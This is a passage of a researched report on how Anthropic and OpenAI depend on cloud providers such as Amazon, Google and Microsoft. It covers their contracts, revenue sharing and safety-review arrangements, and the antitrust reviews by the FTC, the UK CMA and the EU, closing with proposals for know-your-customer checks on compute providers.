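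Anthropic told investors that moving to another provider would be "costly" and "time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, partly because each type of chip needs its own code. The minimum payments add to the cost. If Anthropic moved $11 billion of work from Amazon to Google, it would have to pay Google for the new capacity and might still owe Amazon the $11 billion.

### Whether Anthropic could resist

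Anthropic's best protection is probably its range of suppliers. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. It has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. If Amazon demanded higher prices, Anthropic could place its next order elsewhere. Anthropic still called AWS its primary cloud provider and training partner in a May 2026 funding statement published by GIC, Singapore's state investment fund. But its minimum commitment to Google is now larger than its commitment to Amazon and runs for a shorter time.

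This works better for future orders than in a sudden dispute, because new data centres take years to build and the other suppliers may have no spare machines. The suppliers also share some weaknesses. Anthropic says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's advanced chips, has sometimes been unable to meet demand. Anthropic also warned that some suppliers borrow to build their data centres, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). If credit became harder to get, several of them might deliver late at the same time.

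Anthropic can also shift computing from research to customers. It manages its chips as one shared pool, and serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and its own use of Claude. If one supplier cut it off, Anthropic might be able to keep many customers online by pausing research on the remaining machines. Claude would need to be already working on those machines' chips, and Anthropic would fall behind other labs if the pause lasted.

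Anthropic's cash helps it more with high prices than with shortages. At the end of September, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion it had to pay suppliers over the following year. The public offering then raised about $79 billion before expenses, and a private sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion. Anthropic can afford to rent emergency capacity or pay lawyers through a long dispute, but it can't immediately buy chips that another company has already reserved. About $447.5 billion of its commitments also fall due before the end of 2030, and it will need much higher revenue to pay them.

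Anthropic also sells Claude through direct contracts. If a cloud provider stopped promoting Claude, Anthropic could ask customers to buy from it directly, and it would save the provider's fee on each sale. Some customers could switch easily because they already have a direct account as a backup. Others would need new security reviews and could no longer count Claude towards their cloud spending commitment. A provider could therefore keep many customers even if Anthropic offered them the same model at the same price.

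### What Amazon would lose

Amazon also depends on Anthropic. AWS had a backlog of about $578 billion in signed but undelivered orders at the end of September. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19 percent of that. AWS earns this money only as it delivers the computing, so it can't collect payment for machines it withholds.

Amazon may have even more to lose as an investor. Its shares in Anthropic were worth about $159 billion at the offering price, more than the minimum payment over ten years. Amazon must also cover the cost of chips, buildings and electricity from that payment. Deliberately damaging Anthropic to help Amazon's own models would make sense only if those models gained an enormous amount.

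A break would hurt Anthropic much sooner than Amazon, though. Within hours, Anthropic could lose access to the machines that run Claude. Amazon would lose income gradually, and if computing capacity were short it might rent the machines to someone else, although a new customer would have to adapt its code to Trainium. Amazon could also threaten something much smaller, such as a three-month delay or a slightly higher fee. Amazon could do either with hardly any effect on the value of its shares, and Anthropic might accept either to avoid a dispute with its supplier.

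Google is in a similar position, and it may compete with Anthropic more directly because its Gemini models are among the strongest. Amazon and Google both sell rival AI, as Lichtenberg points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), and they keep the whole price when a customer chooses one of their models over Claude.

### Warnings and documented harm

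The S-1 has more than 90 pages of risk factors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and the warning that cloud providers might favour their own models is one of many. Anthropic has a legal reason to list so many, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. It also acknowledged that its ties to the cloud providers have attracted antitrust scrutiny, though this doesn't prove that those ties have caused harm.

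The filings show that Anthropic pays billions of dollars in fees, can't leave its largest contracts without paying, and depends on partners to collect much of its income. It accepted these terms to grow quickly, and it describes the providers' sales networks as an advantage that any one company would find hard to reproduce. None of the reported figures shows a provider withholding computing to help its own models.

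The earliest public dispute over capacity came in April 2025, when press reports described customers frustrated by limits on their use of Claude on Amazon Bedrock. AWS denied that a shortage of computing was the reason. Cloud services commonly limit each customer's use so that one can't crowd out the others, and a customer who reaches a limit can't easily tell whether the provider is short of machines.

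Anthropic's later admission that it has consistently been short of computing capacity makes a shortage in 2025 more plausible. AWS and Anthropic would both have lost sales from a shortage, so the limits on Claude are weak evidence that Amazon was trying to hold it back. The evidence would be much stronger if AWS had restricted Claude while giving its own models ample capacity on the same kind of machines.

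## OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019 until January 2025, whereas Anthropic was already dealing with both Google and Amazon in 2023. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's models. By September 2026 OpenAI was renting computers from Microsoft's main rivals and selling through one of them, though it still owed Microsoft a share of its sales.

### The original agreement

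Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and became its exclusive cloud provider, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Its total investment has since reached about $13 billion. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) summarised the main terms, which were due to run through 2030:

- OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' programs send requests to its models, ran only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Developers could buy access from OpenAI or from Microsoft, but the requests went to Microsoft's machines either way.
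- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and related technology in its own products, such as its assistant Copilot.
- Each company paid the other a share of certain revenue.

OpenAI got money and computers on a scale available to few research organisations. In return, it gave up the freedom to buy computing from other providers, so if Microsoft was short of chips, OpenAI couldn't simply order more from Amazon. When Microsoft made a much larger investment in 2023, Fortune (2023) described the terms as OpenAI "lending the company to Microsoft" until OpenAI had repaid the money and more.

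OpenAI's one way out was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would allow it to cut Microsoft off from its technology. The companies defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Until October 2025, OpenAI could declare without an outside check that it had reached AGI. Microsoft therefore risked losing its most important AI supplier just as the technology became most valuable.

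### How the companies loosened it

The two companies changed the agreement three times in 15 months:

| | Before 2025 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI could get computing | Azure only | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply it | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Where OpenAI's API could run | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, with new products on Azure first |
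| Microsoft's licence to the models | Exclusive, through 2030 | Exclusive, through 2030 | Exclusive until AGI, and lasting through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | Both ways | Both ways | Both ways | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap |

The January change gave Microsoft a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new order before going to another supplier. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that this cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with Oracle and others.

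In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. It gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to Microsoft (2025). An independent panel must now verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier, also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, allowing it to compete with OpenAI more directly.

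OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing agreement with AWS the following month. In February 2026, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to index.vn. AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that use AI agents.

Microsoft considered suing over the Amazon deal. The dispute was probably about where Frontier could run. Under the October terms, OpenAI could put some products on any cloud but had to keep its API on Azure. Frontier, a platform for agents, does much the same job as an API because it sends requests to a model.

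The April 2026 amendment allows OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud, according to matching statements from Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026). New products still go to Azure first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this exception requires Microsoft to be both unable and unwilling, but Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, takes it to mean either one. Neither company gave a minimum time between a product's release on Azure and its release on other clouds.

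Microsoft's payments from OpenAI no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times republished.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed its own API, Azure and Amazon Bedrock as ways to access the model. It announced all three together, so any head start for Azure was probably short.

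### Who earns money from OpenAI's models

OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 percent of what it earns from its products, including sales through AWS and Google Cloud, according to The Irish Times' source. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models on Azure, but it stopped in April. If a bank spends $10,000 on OpenAI's models, the published terms divide the money roughly like this, before anyone pays for the computing:

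| Where the bank buys | OpenAI gets | Microsoft gets |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from OpenAI | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Through Azure | No share of the sale | $10,000 |
| Through Amazon Bedrock | 80 percent of what it earns after AWS's cut, if the share applies to that amount | The other 20 percent |

OpenAI and Microsoft therefore now compete for individual sales of the same model. OpenAI has a strong reason to win the bank's business itself or send it to AWS, while Microsoft has a strong reason to keep it on Azure. OpenAI still benefits indirectly from Azure sales if they bring its models to companies that later buy more from OpenAI.

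Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* passed on a report by The Information about the size of the cap, which Reuters couldn't verify. At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach $38 billion after $190 billion of sales. Microsoft would then earn nothing from a customer who bought OpenAI's models through AWS, except through its shareholding. (The Irish Times' source thought the cap was probably annual, but both companies call it a "total cap".)

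Microsoft's income from OpenAI has kept growing despite the looser terms. It recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still had $6 billion in unpaid bills when that year ended (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In late October, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) put the figure for a single quarter at $10 billion, about two-thirds more than the quarterly average for the previous year. That was nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, so Microsoft would lose a lot of money if it cut OpenAI off.

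### A joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI also tried to share responsibility for safety. In 2021 they set up a review process under a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's AI Safety Policies, a document prepared for the British government's AI summit in 2023, explains how the process was meant to work:

1. The companies agree on levels of capability that trigger a review.
2. When a model reaches one, their staff write up the risks they have found, how they measured them, and what they have done about them. The evidence can include simulated attacks and tests by outsiders.
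3. The board examines this material before the model's first release or its use in a later product.
4. Microsoft then separately reviews each of its own products that uses the model.

This arrangement could catch problems that one company missed. The same model can behave differently in a search engine and in a programming tool, and Microsoft knows more than OpenAI about how its own products will use the model. But both companies wanted to sell the model, so the board's review was not independent. The board also depended on each company to submit its plans before acting on them.

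### The disputed test in India

Former OpenAI employees say that Microsoft once tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described the 2022 test in India in a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald in June 2024. Some colleagues believed the new version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval. When the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider release.

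Microsoft denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests didn't use GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved it.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, supported Kokotajlo's account in court in May 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a rival lab, had sued the company over its change from a charity into a business, and his lawyers called Campbell as a witness. She testified that Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she thought the companies needed to get used to following their safety rules before they built one that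 was.

Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India complained about strange behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, in November 2022, months before its odd conversations made headlines in the United States. But Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", so the complaint doesn't establish which model Sydney was using.

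Kokotajlo's evidence is second-hand, but Campbell made the same claim under oath. TechCrunch also listed the Indian test among the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It seems more likely than not that some test went ahead without the review that OpenAI's staff expected. Microsoft's records of which model answered the Indian users could settle the question, but it hasn't published them. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI, but Musk's case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict didn't resolve what happened in India.

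Like Microsoft, OpenAI may have skipped a review. Musk's lawyer also claimed, and hoped to prove, that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Microsoft also had influence over who ran OpenAI. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that those directors had lost confidence in the information he gave them. The board reversed its decision after employees sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to bring him back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The employees' support might have been enough to bring him back, particularly since they would soon be able to sell some of their shares. Still, OpenAI's only computing supplier took a side in a dispute about whether OpenAI's directors could oversee the company.

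### Who decides on a release now

OpenAI decides when to release its own models. Under the safety framework it published in December 2023, its leaders decide after receiving advice from an internal safety group, and its board can reverse their decision, according to ETV Bharat. Microsoft decides whether to use a model in Copilot or sell it on Azure. Neither company mentioned the Deployment Safety Board in its announcements of the 2025 and 2026 agreements.

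If OpenAI trained a model, found that it was good at designing biological weapons and kept it for internal research, Microsoft probably couldn't release it. The October 2025 agreement classed models meant only for internal use as research, separate from the models Microsoft could put in its products. Microsoft also had some rights to this research, but in April 2026 OpenAI said it was winding down the transfer of its most advanced research, except where Microsoft needs it to sell products.

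The risk is greater if OpenAI discovers the danger after release. Microsoft's rights cover the model's weights and the code for running and adapting it. OpenAI could withdraw the model from its own API within minutes, but it might need Microsoft's cooperation to remove it from Azure and Copilot. The published terms don't mention a right for OpenAI to recall a model. The October agreement required "appropriate safety guardrails" for any models built after AGI, but it didn't define them or specify who would judge whether they were adequate.

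Microsoft would have good reasons to cooperate, including its reputation and possible liability for harm. It could also be more cautious than OpenAI and, for instance, refuse to offer a model that OpenAI considers safe. That would keep the model out of Microsoft's products, but customers could still get it from OpenAI or AWS.

### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

Until 2025 Microsoft could have stopped almost all of OpenAI's work by withholding computing. OpenAI now also has agreements with AWS and Google Cloud, so Microsoft could stop only the part that runs on Azure. That part is probably still large, since OpenAI's $250 billion Azure order exceeds its $138 billion in agreements with AWS. Anthropic has long divided its work between Amazon and Google, so neither has had the same power over it, although losing either one would still seriously disrupt its work.

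OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how much control they have over their cloud providers' use of their models. Microsoft's licence lets it build products on OpenAI's technology through 2032. Amazon runs copies of Claude on Bedrock and uses Claude in its own products, but it isn't publicly known to have a comparable licence to Anthropic's technology. Anthropic could also require Bedrock customers to accept new data rules before using its most capable models. OpenAI may have less power to impose such conditions on Azure, because Microsoft's rights come from a long-term contract that OpenAI can't change alone.

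OpenAI and Anthropic share their business customers with cloud providers. If a company buys through Azure or Bedrock, the cloud provider holds the account, sends the bill and usually sees the signs of misuse first, as Microsoft did when thieves stole its customers' keys. In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses. By then, Anthropic had been selling through several cloud providers for years.

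OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of the revenue even when a customer buys from OpenAI directly, whereas Anthropic pays cloud providers a fee only on sales made through them. OpenAI's payments continue until they reach a cap or end in 2030.

### Whether more hosts meant less dependence

OpenAI depends less on Microsoft's permission than it did in 2024, when it needed Microsoft's agreement to buy computing elsewhere. In February 2026 it signed a deal with Amazon that Microsoft thought might break OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and within three months Microsoft had agreed to terms that allowed the deal. OpenAI also has more ways to get chips during a shortage, and its customers can reach its models through AWS if Azure fails. Stargate added Oracle, a large supplier from outside the three biggest cloud providers.

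Most of OpenAI's other new suppliers already had close ties to its rivals. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, and Amazon is now investing in OpenAI too. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, also sells Claude and rents computers to Anthropic. Either lab can turn to another provider if one treats it badly, but the same three companies decide how to divide scarce computers between the two labs.

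Using the same hosts also exposes the labs to the same failures. OpenAI and Anthropic once had different main suppliers, so problems at AWS mattered much more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. As OpenAI moves more work to AWS, a major outage there is more likely to disrupt both, and customers who keep one lab as a backup for the other could lose access to both at once. A government that put pressure on the three cloud providers could also influence both labs.

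OpenAI has probably gained more as a company than the industry has gained in resilience. It can now play Microsoft and Amazon against each other in negotiations. A new lab without OpenAI's orders or famous product would still have to rent from many of the same providers and compete for their machines with two labs that those providers partly own.

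## Competition authorities and AI–cloud partnerships

Britain's competition authority began examining the partnerships between the big cloud providers and the leading AI labs in December 2023, and its American counterpart followed the next month. The American study and the three British reviews ended without an order against any of the companies, but they disclosed contract terms that the companies hadn't announced. Separately, the British and European authorities investigated the cloud market itself.

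### The FTC's demand for documents

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers and documents from companies to study how they do business. The FTC put total investment in the companies' three partnerships at more than $20 billion.

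The orders required the partnership contracts, including side letters, and evidence of each provider's influence over its lab's products, prices and staffing. They also covered senior managers' documents from January 2022 onward about exclusivity, privileged access and limits on the lab's freedom to set prices.

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes material the companies supplied until September 2024. The published version hides many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which provider wrote what. The staff said they hadn't assessed whether anyone broke the law.

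### Influence without votes

The staff found several ways a provider could influence a lab without holding voting shares. At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

Some contracts also limited how a lab could sell its models. At least one lab had to keep the models it offered on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own service. If the provider needed four days to install a new model, the lab had to wait four days before selling it to its direct customers. The lab also couldn't attract customers to its own service by offering a substantially better model there.

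AI labs had to spend much of the money that cloud providers invested in them with those same providers, which the FTC staff called "circular spending". Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had reportedly promised to spend at least $4 billion with AWS over five years. Google had invested about $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend more than that with Google, at least $3 billion.

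This arrangement reduces the investor's risk, although the provider still has to pay for the chips and electricity. One provider noted that it could rent the machines to other customers or use them itself if its partner lab ran out of money. Documents from several of the companies linked the investment to the spending commitment, although at least one provider had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the two. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

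The staff also looked at labs outside the partnerships. In 2023 one provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed many chips for a short time and couldn't sign long contracts. This is good evidence that small labs struggled to get chips, but weaker evidence that the provider was protecting its partner, because a shortage favours any customer who can commit billions of dollars in advance.

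### What the providers learned about the labs

A cloud provider knows how much of a lab's output it sells because it bills for those sales. At least one provider also knew how many customers bought directly from its partner lab and tracked the lab's revenue weekly. One company described this kind of financial information as "very sensitive".

Cloud providers also learned about technology from the partnerships. One called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic later accused Chinese labs of distillation, but this provider had access through a partnership. In at least one case, the companies also exchanged engineers, whom one company considered the main way to pass on technical knowledge.

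Knowing the labs' future needs was also valuable. One provider wrote that its partnership gave it a "crystal ball" for planning data centres years ahead. A rival without such a partner would have to guess what kind of machines the next generation of models would need.

Cloud providers can gain some of this knowledge without a partnership. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell their own models in a catalogue alongside those of other companies. At least one of them tracked how often customers chose its models over other companies' models and used the figures in business decisions. A small lab that joins such a catalogue therefore gives a competitor useful information about demand, even if the competitor has never invested in it.

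### The commissioners' disagreement

In their published statements, FTC commissioners agreed that the subject was important but disagreed about how much the study could prove. Chair Lina Khan said in the agency's announcement that the study showed how the partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive startups of what they need.

In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), FTC Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson supported publishing the staff report but objected to its fifth part, which discussed possible effects on competition. He argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip that part or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies didn't control AI labs to blunt the threat those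 labs posed to them.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection and also suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between cloud providers and labs could restrict free speech in the products consumers use.

Ferguson's criticism applies to the report's predictions, such as the suggestion that a provider might deny computing to its partner's rivals. It has little force against what the staff saw in the documents, for example that one provider received weekly revenue figures. Three days after the report appeared, President Trump made Ferguson, the main critic of its predictions, chairman of the agency that would have to follow them up.

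Some of the contracts have changed a great deal since the study:

| What the FTC described | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic had to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon | The minimum is $110.0 billion |
| Anthropic had to spend at least $3 billion with Google | The minimum is $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI can buy computing and sell its products through any cloud |
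| Both labs got their large-scale computing only from cloud companies | Anthropic has also agreed to lease equipment from Broadcom |

Exclusivity, the most obvious restriction on a lab, has weakened since the FTC published its study. Microsoft announced the first change four days later. But Anthropic's spending commitments have grown enormously, so the FTC staff's concern about the cost of leaving a provider applies more strongly now than when they wrote.

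The technical work of leaving a cloud provider has probably changed less. In July 2019 OpenAI, then a much smaller company, agreed to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

### Why Britain did not treat the deals as mergers

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a partnership as a merger only if it meets the conditions of the Enterprise Act 2002. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) sets them out:

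1. Two businesses must have come under common ownership or control.
2. Either the target's UK turnover must exceed a threshold, which was £70 million at the time, or the two companies together must supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK.
3. For a completed deal, the CMA must act within four months of the deal or of learning the important facts about it, whichever is later.

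This law has three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, means being able to affect a company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing some of its plans. The next, de facto control, means being able to decide that policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. A partnership can qualify when one company first reaches any of these levels or moves to a higher one.

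The CMA decided that it had no power to review any of the three partnerships as a merger, but for different reasons:

| Partnership | Decision | The legal question | The CMA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Did the deal meet the turnover or the 25 percent test? | It met neither |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Did Google have material influence over Anthropic? | No |
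| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Had Microsoft moved from material influence to de facto control? | No |

In the Amazon case, the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and the CMA thought such a right could contribute to material influence in some circumstances. But Anthropic's British sales were too small for the answer to matter. The turnover test measures past sales, so it can miss a lab whose technology is important before it has many customers. Anthropic would very likely pass the test today, but the four-month limit means the CMA probably couldn't reopen the 2023 deal. To open a new investigation, it would need a new increase in Amazon's influence.

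By contrast, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did decide the question of influence. Silicon UK quotes its conclusion that the evidence "did not indicate" that Google could materially influence Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares, and its agreements to supply computing and distribute Claude left Anthropic free to use other companies. Anthropic's turnover was too low in this case as well.

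Google also had consultation rights, under a side letter whose first version dated from October 2022. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, the authority learned of these rights only on 18 April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal. An authority that relied on the companies' public announcements would have missed them.

### How close Microsoft came to controlling OpenAI

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. By the time the CMA investigated, it was too late to challenge Microsoft's acquisition of that influence, so the CMA had to show that Microsoft had since gained the power to decide OpenAI's commercial policy.

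The CMA's investigation began after OpenAI's directors dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. According to its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before it became public. The CMA found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's staff and executives also played an important part. It concluded that Microsoft had influenced events but had not driven them or chosen the new board.

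The CMA found that Microsoft's exclusive supply of computing gave it a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later supplied examples of how Microsoft used its position.

Contract rights mattered as well. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. Too much of the published decision is redacted to show whether Microsoft stopped it. But OpenAI sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests by finding other investors and sources of computing.

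The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but not control. It relied partly on the looser computing terms that Microsoft had announced six weeks earlier, so the same investigation might have ended differently in 2024. It also stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

The CMA formally launched its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, as its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows. Critics of the timing suggested that government pressure on regulators to favour economic growth had shaped the result, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The one-day inquiry is poor evidence of such pressure, because the CMA had already been collecting documents for more than a year. The long delay before the launch probably mattered more,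 since it gave the companies time to change the contract under review.

### Rules for the whole cloud market

A market investigation can examine competition without deciding whether one company controls another. The CMA was running one on cloud services at the same time, and in January 2025 it provisionally found that AWS, Microsoft and Google had strong positions in the specialised computing that AI needs. It also provisionally found that access to leading models wasn't yet a major reason for customers to choose a cloud provider, though it might become one.

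In its final decision in July 2025, the CMA concluded that competition in British cloud services wasn't working well. AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the main infrastructure market, and technical obstacles and fees for moving data out meant that customers rarely switched providers. The CMA also objected to Microsoft charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on AWS or Google Cloud, so the case covered harm to Amazon as well as Amazon's own market position.

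The decision didn't impose new duties on either company. The inquiry group recommended that, early in 2026, the CMA prioritize investigating whether AWS and Microsoft had "strategic market status". This legal label applies to a company with substantial, entrenched power in a digital activity and allows the CMA to write rules for its conduct.

The European Commission took a similar step on 18 November 2025, when it opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restricts large platforms called gatekeepers. Two concern whether AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers even though they don't meet the law's usual numerical thresholds. The Commission aimed to finish these in about 12 months, and a company it designates then has six months to comply. The third concerns whether the law's obligations, which lawmakers wrote largely with consumer platforms in mind, suit cloud computing.

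The EU's Data Act already applies to cloud providers of every size. Since September 2025, customers have generally been able to leave with no more than two months' notice, followed by a transition period that normally lasts up to 30 days. A provider may charge a departing customer no more than the move costs the provider, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching at all.

The ban doesn't cover some costs that matter to AI customers. A bank that uses two clouds permanently, perhaps to keep a backup route to Claude, may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them. The law also doesn't count penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early as switching charges, so a European lab that had promised to spend €1 billion with one provider could move its data elsewhere without charge and still owe most of the €1 billion.

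### New competitors, on the incumbents' terms

The providers argue that their investments made the AI market more competitive. After the CMA's decision, Amazon said its investment in Anthropic was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) had told the CMA that the two companies overlapped only in developing foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as Claude, and that the CMA had counted more than 300 competitors in that field.

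Critics saw the deals as a way to keep new companies from becoming a threat. A civil society submission published by the free-expression group Article 19 (2024) argued that large technology companies were bringing startups under their control and had structured the deals to avoid scrutiny. It asked the CMA to review all the partnerships together, because separate reviews would miss the combined effect that three deals could have.

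Most of the 300 competitors can't afford to train a frontier model, so their number is weak evidence of competition. At least one company in the FTC's study believed that only a few could surpass the best models of the day. But Amazon's argument is strong when it comes to models, because Anthropic now competes with Amazon's and Google's own models and would have struggled to grow so fast without the two companies' money and computing power.

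The critics have the better case about the cloud. CCIA argued in the deal's favour that nobody expected Anthropic to compete with Amazon in cloud infrastructure. But this also means that Anthropic's success strengthens AWS, whose chips it helps to improve and whose data centres it has promised to fill. The partnerships created competition between models, but they tied the new competitors to the companies that already dominated cloud infrastructure.

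### Sign-in, billing and safety

The Digital Markets Act comes closest to regulating the shared systems through which customers reach Claude. It bars gatekeepers from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with them. If this rule applied to AWS, Amazon couldn't use Anthropic's billing records to sell its own models to Claude's largest customers.

The same law forbids a gatekeeper to require businesses that sell through its platform to use its identification or payment service. This rule seems relevant to Claude Platform on AWS, where customers sign in through IAM and pay through AWS. But Anthropic agreed to this arrangement and also sells Claude directly, and AWS could reply that it doesn't require anyone to use either system. The Commission would have to decide how a rule that fits app stores applies to a product designed to let customers use their AWS login and bill.

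The Data Act helps less with sign-in than with stored files. Under the Act, a departing customer can take its security and access-rights settings along. The bank from the earlier examples could export the policy that keeps its analyst out of the merger workspace, but the policy would be useless on Google Cloud because it refers to AWS operations and an AWS workspace. The bank would have to write new permissions, set up new logs and test both.

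Easier switching between clouds could make misuse harder to detect by helping attackers spread their requests over more of them. A ban on cloud providers using customer data could also stop AWS from warning Anthropic about a stolen account. Regulators can avoid this by writing an exception into the rules that lets a provider's security staff share warnings while keeping the data from its sales and model teams.

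None of these laws can be used to check whether a lab has tested a model properly. Competition policy can affect safety indirectly by making a lab less dependent on its host, whether the host wants a model released early or delayed.

Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board shows how overseeing AI labs can conflict with limiting cloud providers' market power. Microsoft gained the right to a non-voting observer in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. An observer might have noticed if OpenAI's directors were ignoring a safety warning, but would have worked for OpenAI's largest investor, which also wanted to sell OpenAI's models.

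## Proposals to make cloud providers check their AI customers

An AI lab that rents its chips can't easily hide a large project from its cloud provider. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that governments make cloud providers check which customers are training powerful models and cut off those that break the rules. The United States has tried to write parts of this idea into law, but none appears to have taken effect.

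### What the providers would do

Banks must find out who their customers are and report suspicious payments. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing make similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The checks would apply only above a threshold, which they suggested initially setting near the amount of computing used for models such as GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time.

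For each customer above the threshold, the provider would:

- record its directors and its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it;
- compare these names with government registers and sanctions lists;
- ask what the computing is for, and whether the customer rents it on to anyone else;
- watch for changes, such as signs that a customer who planned to run a finished model is training a new one;
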